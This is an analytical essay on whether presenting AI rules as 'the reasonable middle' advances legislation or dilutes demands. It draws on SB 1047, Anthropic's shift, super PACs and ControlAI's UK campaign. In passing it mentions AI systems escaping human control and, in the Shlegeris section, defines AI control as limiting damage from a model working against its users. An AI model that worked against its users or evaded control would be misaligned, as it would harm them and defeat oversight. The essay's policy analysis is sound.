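# Does claiming the reasonable middle change AI policy, or only blur disagreements?

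## What the reasonable middle is and how its effect can be measured

Since 2023, governments have been arguing over how far to regulate the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some people want the companies to stop building them, while others want the state to leave the companies mostly alone. Many proposals fall in between, such as safety tests, published safety plans and outside audits. Their backers often recommend them as the reasonable middle, which sensible people could agree on if extremists moderated their demands. Supporters credit this approach with getting laws passed. Critics think it mostly removes the demands that mattered and hides a real disagreement about how dangerous the technology is.

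People use "the middle" to mean two things. A *middle position* is a view whose content lies between two others, whatever its holder calls it. *Middle positioning* is presenting a proposal as reasonable because it lies between two extremes. One can easily occur without the other. A company can advertise a plan as a middle way when it gives the company's own side nearly everything, and a scholar can hold a view that falls between two others without having reached it by compromise.

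### Who stands where

Most of the argument is about *frontier models*, the most capable AI models of their time. Laws usually define them by computing power and company revenue. Four broad camps do most of the arguing in the United States.

One camp wants a *pause*, a voluntary or legally required halt to training more capable models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It drew over 30,000 signatures, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), it wants an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, because it expects a superintelligent system with the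 wrong goals to wipe out humanity.

A second camp would let development continue under binding rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined it in June 2026. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test every AI model above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block a release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

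Until then Anthropic had sided with people who want only transparency laws. Such a law requires companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents, but it gives nobody the power to stop a release. Much of what companies disclose is a *safety framework*, a published policy on what a company will test for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. (Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy.) Amodei defends the earlier stance by arguing that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

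The few-rules camp has the most visible political funding. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums), started in August 2025 with $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and that its positions would mostly match those of David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser.

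The line from "no rules" to "pause" is only a rough guide, and people move along it. When Amodei urged companies in September 2026 to slow frontier development, OpenAI backed the proposal, a year after its president had helped to fund Leading the Future. White reported in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that Sacks dismissed the safety claims. Other people do not fit on the line at all. The scholars whom Oldenburg and Papyshev call critical AI scholars worry about present-day surveillance, exploitation of workers and racial bias, and have little interest in predictions of either apocalypse or techno-utopia. A law against biased hiring software, for example, has no sensible place on the line.

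### Several middles at once

At least three of the four camps have claimed the middle. In 2024 the California legislature sent the governor SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on frontier developers. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called it "a light touch, commonsense measure" in his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute in November, Londoño (2026) asked for "sensible, light-touch regulation" instead of the "heavy-handed" kind. Both called what they wanted light-touch, although Wiener wanted new legal duties for AI developers and Cato wanted to limit such duties.

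Rival super PACs have also used "sensible" to describe the AI policies they support. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Leading the Future supports "sensible guardrails". According to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, the founders of two opposing super PACs, which favor regulation, promised to resist anyone trying to "buy their way out of sensible AI regulation".

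Google's version is the most explicit. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) complains of "a false choice between over-regulation and no regulation" and announces "a middle way". Under his plan, an industry-backed organization with federal oversight would set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. This is a middle position compared with no regulation at all, but it is close to the lighter end of the range when compared with Amodei's mandatory tests and blocking power.

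People who claim the middle may be sincere, but their claim carries almost no information about what a proposal contains. In December 2023, Axios' *AI's reality road* described a loose coalition of banks, philanthropists, unions and the White House that was building a "middle road" on AI. It noted that the members were "not necessarily neutral or moderate" and had their own interests to push, and that their progress could lower the pressure on Congress to regulate.

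### A thesis that readers took for a midpoint

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a view that people often call moderate. It shows how a substantive position differs from a halfway point. They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription. They argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet. Its abilities may improve quickly, but its effects on society will take decades, because somebody has to build products, firms have to reorganize around them, and dangerous uses have to pass safety checks. They also argue that humans can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

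The reasonable middle leads to specific policies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue against licensing regimes and against restrictions on models that anyone can download. They would rather build *resilience*, a society's capacity to absorb harm, through measures such as better cyber defenses for hospitals and power grids or better screening of synthetic biology orders.

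Nobody arrives at that list by averaging. Still, the two do contrast their view with "both utopian and dystopian visions", and its reception has been confused. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) presents it as one of three broad views, alongside a "mirage" view on which AI is overhyped. Other readers have treated it as the skeptical extreme and gone looking for a compromise between it and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such mixtures risk becoming an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they turn out to be wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale rather than slightly. A midpoint does not fail like that; it ends up roughly half right whichever side wins. (In the same guide they also suggest that a reader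 in search of moderation may find their essay "is already the middle ground", so they are not above a little middle positioning themselves.)

### Why "between" depends on the ends

Amodei, by contrast, is one person whom critics at opposite ends of the debate have placed in different positions. In a long essay of January 2026, he warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks, as Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reported. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about AI more than Amodei does, read this as "an attempt to look like a sensible middle ground" that caricatured the more worried side. Later that year, the Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* cast Amodei as the doomsayer.

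Whether a proposal counts as the middle depends on the alternatives it is compared with. Mandatory testing is a middle position on a list that runs from a pause to voluntary audits. It becomes the extreme if the pause is dropped from the list, and looks milder if a permanent worldwide ban is added. The middle also depends on how the poles are named. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, objects to framing the debate as "doomers" against "optimists", since few people who raise safety concerns think humanity is doomed, and nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". He thinks the real divide is over whether superintelligence is a serious prospect, and that most so-called optimists are skeptics about that. On his account, someone halfway between doom and optimism holds a middle position on a different question from the one that divides the two sides.

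The *argument to moderation* is the fallacy of concluding that a view is true, or a policy right, because it lies between two others. If one engineer says a bridge will carry forty tons and another says ten, the average doesn't make it safe to drive a twenty-five-ton truck over it. Averaging helps when several people estimate the same quantity and their errors fall independently on both sides of the true value. The AI camps don't meet that condition, because they disagree about what sort of thing they are estimating.

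Narayanan and Kapoor use this point to argue against compromise in policy. A government could limit the number of organizations that can build powerful AI. If uncontrollable superintelligence is coming, the limit may help, because a few builders are easier to watch. If AI is a normal technology, the limit concentrates the market and leaves everyone exposed to the same flaws. Releasing models openly may hurt in the first case and help in the second. A half-strength limit could therefore allow enough models to make control fail while still concentrating the market. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for measures such as transparency, which reduce risk on either view. But the merit of these measures is that both views support them, not that they fall midway between the two.

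A compromise can be justified because it can pass, regardless of whether the view behind it is true. Amodei says the transparency laws and similar measures that Anthropic used to favor "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible."

### The Overton window and the radical flank

The standard name for what feels possible in politics is the Overton window. In the mid-1990s, Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank, wanted to explain to potential donors how an organization that neither fights elections nor votes on bills could still influence policy, according to the center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025). His colleagues named the idea after him after he died in 2003.

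Russell (2006), the Center's earliest published essay on the subject for general readers, describes a yardstick standing on end, with the most extreme policies on an issue at the two ends and all the others in between. The *Overton window* is the stretch of the yardstick that politicians can support at a given time without serious political damage. Overton's usual example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s, a politician there could propose small changes for home schooling but could not seriously consider charter schools, which are publicly funded and independently run. Later, charter schools entered the window, and new restrictions on home schooling dropped out at the bottom.

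Popular use has lost some of this. The window covers the policies a politician can safely back, which can include terrible ones. Lehman (2009) insists that politicians rarely move the window and mostly react to social movements and changes in public opinion. Russell's think tank shifts it through research and education. His essay does not mention the familiar tactic of demanding something outrageous so that the real demand looks mild. That tactic may work, but it needs separate evidence.

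In June 2026, a government power to block dangerous models looked to be outside the range of policies Washington would seriously consider, or at the very edge of it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that Anthropic's ideas went "far beyond" anything then under serious consideration. By September, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate, and in November Londoño warned about the new Congress's appetite for regulation.

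A movement's radicals also affect its moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) defines a *radical flank* as a group within a larger movement whose agenda or tactics are perceptibly more radical than those of other groups in it. The *radical flank effect* is the help (positive) or harm (negative) that such a group does to the movement's moderates. Experiments suggest that radical agendas and radical tactics have different effects, so the two need to be considered separately. The 2023 pause letter combined a radical agenda with a very mild tactic. Activists who blockaded an office to demand published safety plans would be using a radical tactic for a moderate agenda.

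### Three questions and a ledger

Finding out whether middle positioning moved policy or diluted it requires looking at particular laws and asking whether each law changed, which named demands survived, and what would probably have happened without that positioning.

The first effect, a change in the law, is measured against the *status quo*, the rules that stay in force if no new proposal passes. Speeches and voluntary pledges do not count. The second is measured with a *demand ledger*, which lists a campaign's named demands and shows which ones lawmakers kept, weakened or dropped at each stage. *Dilution* is the loss or weakening of a named demand between the first proposal and the final law.

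Take an invented state with a forty-seat senate, no AI law, and a bill that makes four demands.

| Demand | First proposal | After committee | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Outside body tests each frontier model before release | Company tests its own model | Company tests its own model and publishes a summary | Weakened |
| Power to block | State can stop a release | Court can stop a release at the state's request | None | Dropped |
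| Incident reports | Within 3 days | Within 3 days | Within 3 days | Kept |
| Whistleblowers | Companies may not punish staff who report dangers | Same | Same | Kept |

The law changed, and two of the four demands came through whole. Whether the campaign did well is still open. Suppose the bill passed 21 to 19, and one of the 21 had said in writing that she would vote no unless the blocking power went. She was the *pivotal legislator*, the lawmaker whose vote decides whether a proposal passes, and the real choice was between this law and none. Now suppose it passed 33 to 7, and the sponsor had given up the blocking power before anyone asked, in order to look moderate. The ledger is identical, but this time the concession probably bought nothing. (Only probably. Opponents may have stayed quiet because of the concession, so what they said and did beforehand matters more than the final margin.)

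A ledger can also mislead by giving every row the same weight, though the blocking power may have mattered more than the other three demands together. A campaign can pad its first draft with demands it plans to trade away, which makes ordinary bargaining look like dilution. The result also depends on when one stops counting. If the legislature adds outside testing two years later because companies already have testing teams, the weak law worked as a *ratchet*, a small reform that is hard to undo and makes the next one easier. If Congress instead passes an even weaker law with *preemption*, which overrides state laws on the same subject, even the demands marked "kept" are lost.

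What would have happened otherwise is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can rerun the legislative process. In the case of radical flanks, Simpson and colleagues point out that a group may turn radical because its moderate rivals are already winning, and a historian who sees the two together can easily get the cause backwards. The same mistake is possible with middle positioning, since sponsors may start calling a bill moderate once it already looks likely to pass. Outside events also make the effect harder to isolate. Amodei attributes policymakers' new openness in 2026 largely to evidence of what the models could do, above all the cybersecurity risks revealed by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If he is right, some of the laws that followed would have had a good chance of passing however their sponsors described them.

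## The case that the middle moves policy

Most of the writers who make the best case for modest requests are worried about AI themselves. They want stronger rules than the ones in force, but they disagree with campaigners for a pause about how to get them. They recommend asking for a little at a time, from people who are able to say yes. Hardly any of them recommends calling a proposal the middle, so their case supports claiming the middle only where the label helps a modest request succeed.

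Trevor Levin, who helps the grantmaker Open Philanthropy decide what to fund in AI governance, made this case in May 2024, speaking for himself. He thought AI safety advocates relied too much on the image of the Overton window, which makes outrageous demands look safe because nobody trying to open a window shuts it by accident. In politics, he argued, such a demand can backfire by making its whole side look unreasonable. He thought advocates should pay more attention to the image of a ratchet. The effective people he saw in Washington looked for small wins that were good in themselves and left less to ask for later. Levin knew of little systematic evidence either way and asked his readers for some, so much of this debate rests on practitioners' experience.

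### Credibility as a shortcut

An aide with half an hour to spend on AI can't work out whether a particular computing threshold makes sense. According to Levin, policymakers with so little time rely heavily on signs of credibility and consensus. A modest request from a respectable organization does well on both, while a radical request may be rejected before anyone considers its merits.

The early history of AI policy fits Levin's claim. Anton Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025) traces the field's first successes to experts who briefed leaders before anyone else did. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent safety advocates repeatedly, and Britain went on to found an AI Safety Institute and host an international summit. Politicians in 2023 knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed anyone who could explain it. Leicht, a researcher on the politics of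 AI, thinks this advantage has gone, because politicians now believe, often wrongly, that they understand the subject, and anyone can quickly look up which side an expert took on SB 1047. If he is right, credibility worked best before there was an organized fight, which is a narrower claim than Levin's.

Two people who replied to Levin doubted the mechanism. One, with long experience in Washington, didn't think policymakers cared much about credibility and consensus, except perhaps in the executive branch. The other, an advocate, had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. None complained that ideas were too radical. The closest complaint was about visitors who couldn't understand why a proposal was stuck, for example because it needed one committee's approval and somebody else's money. The advocate said groups ruin their reputations by being uninformed or rude,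 or by having nothing specific to request.

This evidence is informal, and few people tell a visitor directly that his ideas are mad, but it is still more than Levin had. He answered that being radical and being ignorant are separate faults, but that larger requests need better explanations. Radical requests are also usually harder to carry out. Congress knows how to amend an export control law, whereas an agency that licenses the training of AI models would have to start from nothing.

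ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has since tried the opposite approach in Britain. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that the group briefed over 150 lawmakers on the risk of human extinction, and that 112 of them backed its campaign. Alfour, who devised the plan, concludes that most policymakers had never heard the argument, and that policy organizations worry too much about respectability. This level of support suggests that lawmakers will listen to talk of extinction. But a lawmaker risks little by backing a campaign, and doing so doesn't itself change policy.

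### A request that several camps can make

A modest request may also win support from people who agree on little else. Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (2024) begins with a feud between two groups that both want regulation. The "doomers" fear that AI will escape human control. The "ethicists" want action on present-day harms, and some of them regard talk of extinction as a trick by tech companies to change the subject. Arnold and Toner argue that industry lobbyists face no opposition while the two groups attack each other.

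Their remedy is a list of measures that each camp could support for its own reasons:

- more AI expertise inside government
- better science for measuring what AI systems can do
- independent audits
- a public system for tracking incidents, with powers to investigate
- mandatory disclosure by developers
- clear liability for harm

Arnold and Toner's list, like Narayanan and Kapoor's exception for transparency, covers policies that both camps could support. For example, an outside auditor could check the same system for racial bias and for whether it helps people make bioweapons. One of the larger proposals is an official board to supervise AI auditors, modeled on the one that oversees the auditors of public companies. Arnold and Toner admit that none of this would necessarily be easy. They cite no AI law passed by such an alliance, and argue instead from the general record of unlikely allies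 in Washington.

Leicht is less hopeful about coalitions. He accepts that both parties can quietly pass a measure that voters aren't watching, which is known as "Secret Congress". But this works only when the measure asks little of anyone. If it imposes a large burden, one party can publicize it to score points. Leicht thinks many safety demands are open to this attack, because opponents can present them as Democratic red tape or as a gift to China. A wide coalition is then partly a sign that its members haven't asked for much. He also warns against joining forces with environmentalists over data centers, or with industries that fear automation, because their opponents would then oppose safety advocates too.

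### What a small law leaves behind

Levin's main example of a ratchet was a reporting duty in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The law firm Taft's *Federal AI De-Regulation Begins With Day One of Trump Administration* summarizes the duty as requiring developers of high-risk AI systems to give the government their safety test results before release. This was a minor request compared with licensing or a pause, but Levin argued that it would leave behind an office to collect information about frontier models, the legal power to demand that information, and officials used to handling it. Later reformers could then expand the office and its powers rather than create them. People would also get used to the idea that the government should have this information.

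The legal power lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and three days later signed another that told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one (Federal Register, 2025). The Commerce Department had been trying to make the reporting duty more secure through a standing rule, which its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed in September 2024 in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). In February 2026 a public tracker still listed the rule as a proposal.

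The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had also set up in the Commerce Department, did survive. It relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. Fortune (2025) noted that revoking the order had not abolished the institute, but expected staff cuts to close it. Instead, the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus to "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

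Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would write the center into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, whereas Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for 2026. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said even $20 million was not enough, and he offered an amendment for $100 million before withdrawing it. Republicans were arguing over how much to enlarge an office that a Democratic administration had created, which is close to what Levin predicted.

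The day after the committee's vote, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that the center under debate had been told to stop publishing its test results (*CAISI Letter*, 2026).

By November the center had changed its name again and had no permanent leader, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its annual budget of $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration had meanwhile set up testing of advanced models before release, but the scheme was only voluntary and had a 30-day window. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause saying that the executive order behind the scheme must not be read as creating mandatory licensing.

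The voluntary office outlived the enforceable legal duty. An executive order is a poor test of a ratchet, though, because the next president can revoke it with a signature, while repealing a statute takes a new majority. But statutes are hard to pass. The Washington veteran who replied to Levin pointed out that Congress now passes few bills, and that these tend to be either transformative, like Obamacare, or huge packages it has to pass, like the periodic renewal of the aviation authority. On this view, seeking small wins is out of date. But the packages include many small proposals, so a modest request can still become law. Levin's own model was the farm lobby, which quietly makes friends with everybody and collects tens of billions of dollars in subsidies every year.

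Leicht, who shares Levin's distrust of radical demands, would reject some small wins. If a state AI law drives three startups away, opponents will cite the headline in the next big fight. Leicht calls such victories "poisoned" and doubts that a law in Texas could do enough good to justify the risk.

The ratchet also needs time. Levin conceded that if there is no time to build on small wins, advocates should take even a 2 percent chance of getting the policy they think would work. If there were five years, he would rather win a little in 2024 and a little more in 2026, and be well placed by 2029. He thought the time left would decide the choice only if powerful AI were about three years away, which would be May 2027, counting from his post.

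### Guilt by association

Levin said he regularly heard people cite "bombing datacenters", an idea from a 2023 TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Sometimes it seemed to make milder ideas look reasonable, but people often used it as proof that the "doomers" want crazy things and should be ignored. Levin did not object to alarming statements that warned of a danger without demanding a particular drastic act, and he welcomed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, for that reason.

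In September 2025, Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* extended the worry from single proposals to mass campaigning. Most people outside the field don't know its arguments, so a protest that makes the news will shape what they think "AI safety" is. Opponents can then blame research groups for the protesters' mistakes, especially if the same funders pay for both. Leicht grants that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly distinct, but he doubts that a movement built with money from AI safety funders could ever look distinct enough.

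Leicht also fears for the public support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. He credits popular opposition, voiced by the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and thinks it worked because it was plainly genuine. If safety funders had organized it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the people who called in as paid.

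Movements also need a fixed, simple demand, while useful AI policy keeps changing. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have been unworkable by 2025. Leicht prefers narrow groups with real constituencies, and names as an example Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against AI-generated child abuse material.

Leicht's Senate example fits the wider case poorly, because loud populists won that vote, not credible experts asking for modest things. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. Leicht has not softened his position. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt the construction of data centers, he called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in *Press Play To Continue*. According to a critical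 reply, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, he expects only the radical wings of both parties to support a pause. The bill fits that expectation, since its sponsors are two of the most left-wing members of Congress. But the guilt-by-association argument predicts that moderate groups would lose votes because of such a bill, and its introduction doesn't show that they did.

### Learning from specific requests

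The last argument is that moderates get better feedback on their ideas. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) describes his work at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that looks for cheap precautions AI companies could take. His audience is company staff who know the technology well, so they notice when he bluffs and find the weak parts of his arguments, and he can then look for better ones. He also makes specific requests and sees whether anyone acts on them, whereas a campaigner who addresses the public may never find out whether a politician who expressed sympathy was sincere.

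Shlegeris hedges this heavily. He says the advantage isn't a strong reason to think moderates have the right overall strategy, and that he is excited about many radical projects. He is also talking mainly about companies, though he thinks people who seek small changes from governments get many of the same benefits. When a reader asked whether the approach had succeeded, the answer was mostly that AI companies were researching "AI control" (methods for limiting the damage a model could do even if it worked against its users) and planned to some extent to adopt it, a change in company practice that no law required.

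Several readers thought the lessons might be the wrong ones. One argued that the better you know people, the harder it is to see them as doing harm, and that this may be the most basic reason industries capture the regulators who oversee them. Another remarked that nearly all the advantages on Shlegeris's list apply even more to working as a physicist. Quick, expert feedback may come from choosing questions because they are easier to answer, rather than because they matter more.

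Yudkowsky objected more harshly, arguing that moderates choose beliefs because they sound moderate. His two examples from Open Philanthropy's circle were a forecast, based on comparisons with biological brains, whose median date for human-level AI was about 2050, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent. Other readers pointed out that the forecast had very wide error bars and gave roughly a one-in-four chance by 2040, and that Yudkowsky had misdescribed one of Carlsmith's estimates. He conceded the second point. The 2050 date now looks too late, but that shows only that the forecast was wrong. Yudkowsky would need more than two examples to show that a wish to seem moderate misled its makers.

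Another reader pointed out that Shlegeris had defended moderate strategies while Yudkowsky was attacking moderate beliefs, and that a person can have one without the other. Shlegeris himself does. He thinks AI companies are "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world", but he spends most of his time thinking about inexpensive changes they could make.

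## The case that the middle blurs disagreements

Shlegeris states both his fear and his modest requests. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks many people in AI policy share the fear but tell lawmakers only about the requests. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he calls this cowardice. On his account, someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but warns a senator only about bioweapons is being cowardly, even if she gives that warning bluntly. People usually do this to sound reasonable, so his criticism applies to many claims to the reasonable middle.

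### A rule without its reason

Soares's main example is SB 1047, the California bill. He advised friends who were helping to draft it to say outright that AI threatened human extinction, and to write rules strong enough to deal with that threat. The bill instead "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports", in his rather dismissive summary. The legislature removed what little force the first drafts had, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the result. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if they had watered it down a little more.

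Soares drew the opposite lesson from national politicians' objections, inferring that the politicians never understood the bill as a response to the danger that AI may kill everybody. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put "artificial roadblocks" in the way of competing with China, and J.D. Vance said it would "entrench the tech incumbents". People make these objections to regulating any young industry, and neither objection addresses that danger.

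Soares also thinks a mild request counts as evidence against the fear behind it. If an engineer says a tower is about to collapse and then asks for an annual maintenance report, the owner will doubt the warning or suspect that the engineer sells reports. Soares calls this "fishy". A lawmaker who can't connect the rule to the stated danger will look for another motive, such as the familiar one of helping large companies shut out small ones.

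The quotations are weak evidence for this. As Soares quotes them, both men were talking about regulation in general, and neither had a vote in the California legislature. They might have said the same about a bill with "extinction" in its title.

In the online discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Shlegeris asked who would have switched to supporting SB 1047 because it was stronger. He said it surely wouldn't have been the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it and had probably persuaded Newsom. Soares named nobody, but answered that he had wanted a different bill, openly about extinction, and not the same bill with a few more restrictions. He recalled telling the drafters that such a bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he allowed that his memory might be hindsight. By his own recollection, then, his advice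 would have lowered the chance of a law in 2024, and that drawback looks small now mainly because Newsom vetoed the milder bill anyway.

### Speaking as if ashamed

Soares argues that listeners are very good at noticing embarrassment, and that if a speaker treats a belief as shameful, listeners will too. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that self-improving AI systems might start to wipe out humanity in as little as three years.

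His other evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. The SB 1047 drafter who had rejected his advice said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window. The drafter added that blunt speech working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

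Endorsing a book is also very different from casting a vote. Most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private had been willing to do so publicly, as one would expect if the subject were still politically risky, which is the cautious advocates' main argument.

Shlegeris agreed that nobody should sound ashamed of a belief, but he warned against treating a claim as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and they lose the chance to say "actually that's not obvious". He admitted that a blog post had criticized him for making this mistake in a talk. He would state his concerns plainly and say which parts he expects people to find harder to accept. Soares accepted most of this. He had mainly meant that people who argue among themselves over whether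 the risk is 25 or 90 percent forget to tell outsiders that they all think the situation is reckless.

Hedging can also accurately reflect what someone believes. Another participant put the risk nearer 25 percent and feared that a badly designed stop would make many possible futures worse. He compared the slogan "this should stop" to what Iranian leftists said of the Shah's regime. They were right in a sense, but a great deal depended on how it stopped.

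### Who gets to set the ends

A middle also moves when one of the ends moves. Suppose policies run from 0, no rules, to 10, a pause, and a legislator picks the midpoint between what the two sides ask for. If safety campaigners ask for 10 and industry asks for 0, she settles on 5. If the campaigners ask for 6 to look sensible, she settles on 3. Industry can then call 3 extreme, and if the campaigners retreat to 3, she settles on 1.5, even though industry is still asking for 0.

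Something like this happened to Amodei. He had criticized "doomerism," but the Washington Examiner still cast him as a doomsayer. Soares suspects that SB 1047 did similar damage from the safety side. In his view, a mild bill from people known to fear extinction gave everyone the impression that serious people don't mention extinction and that annual reports would more or less solve the problem.

But the arithmetic works only if legislators split the difference. The legislator with the deciding vote might instead prefer 2 and compare each bill with the status quo of 0. She would then vote for anything below 4, because it is closer to what she wants than having no rules. Campaigners who ask for 3 would get it, while those who insist on 10 would get nothing. So the argument that moderates give ground without gaining anything in return depends on how the deciding lawmaker chooses, which neither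 Soares nor Alfour establishes.

### One word for several policies

"Safety" can mean a halt to AI development, a license, a mandatory test or a published report. People who would vote against each other's bills can all say they support safety. Even Leading the Future, the few-rules camp's super PAC network, supports "sensible guardrails".

The blurring also happens among the people who worry most. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay described people who privately think "obviously I wish it would stop" but have reservations about how to stop. They tell outsiders that stopping is naive and that companies should continue with some safeguards. A lawmaker who hears this will reasonably conclude that the experts oppose a pause, when many of them would want one if they thought it could be done well. Shlegeris said he had sometimes erred in this direction and was trying to avoid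 doing so.

Alfour's February 2026 essay turns this into a theory about institutions. He argues that every kind of person who fears extinction can find something respectable to do that doesn't involve telling lawmakers about the danger. An investor can put money into Anthropic, an engineer can join a company's safety department or an organization that tests models, and a policy expert can join a think tank that rarely mentions extinction. A donor can fund any of them. Alfour grants that each choice is defensible, but he objects that together they have left the public and its leaders hearing about the danger ten years late. He calls the force behind the pattern "the Spectre" and says it is a dynamic, not a conspiracy.

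Alfour's remedy is ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan. Staff get a lawmaker's attention, usually with a cold email, explain the extinction risk in person, and ask for a public commitment. He says staff more or less skip persuasion, because lawmakers already care about staying alive.

### What 125 lawmakers signed

The number of British lawmakers backing the campaign rose from 112 when Alfour wrote to 125 by May 5, 2026, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the elected Commons and the unelected Lords, and the other 32 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff members had done the parliamentary work in sixteen months, starting with no contacts. Nearly half of the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign signed afterward. The authors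 declare a conflict of interest because their group collaborates with ControlAI.

The text these lawmakers signed is milder than the briefings. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI company chiefs have called extinction risk a global priority, but a signatory doesn't have to agree with them. It then asserts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It doesn't mention a pause, a license or a ban. Someone who wants AI development halted and someone who wants companies to file an annual report could both sign it, so the statement somewhat blurs their disagreement, even though the campaign opposes such blurring.

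Signing also takes little effort. A skeptical reader of Alfour's essay counted 35 members of Parliament (MPs) among the 112 supporters and pointed out that 33 of them had signed a motion about chatbots the same month. He looked up five of the 35 at random and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. By May the supporters still included only about 7 percent of the Commons. lgonza cites Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign for a climate law, which collected 412 MPs' signatures on a nonbinding motion. Britain passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after that campaign began. Easy signatures can evidently come before a law, but the Big Ask had nearly two-thirds of the Commons, a coalition of more than 100 organizations, and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs.

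Some supporters have since done more than sign. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it. In September he introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). On November 19 Lake led the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, which Davies previewed that morning (*Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, 2026).

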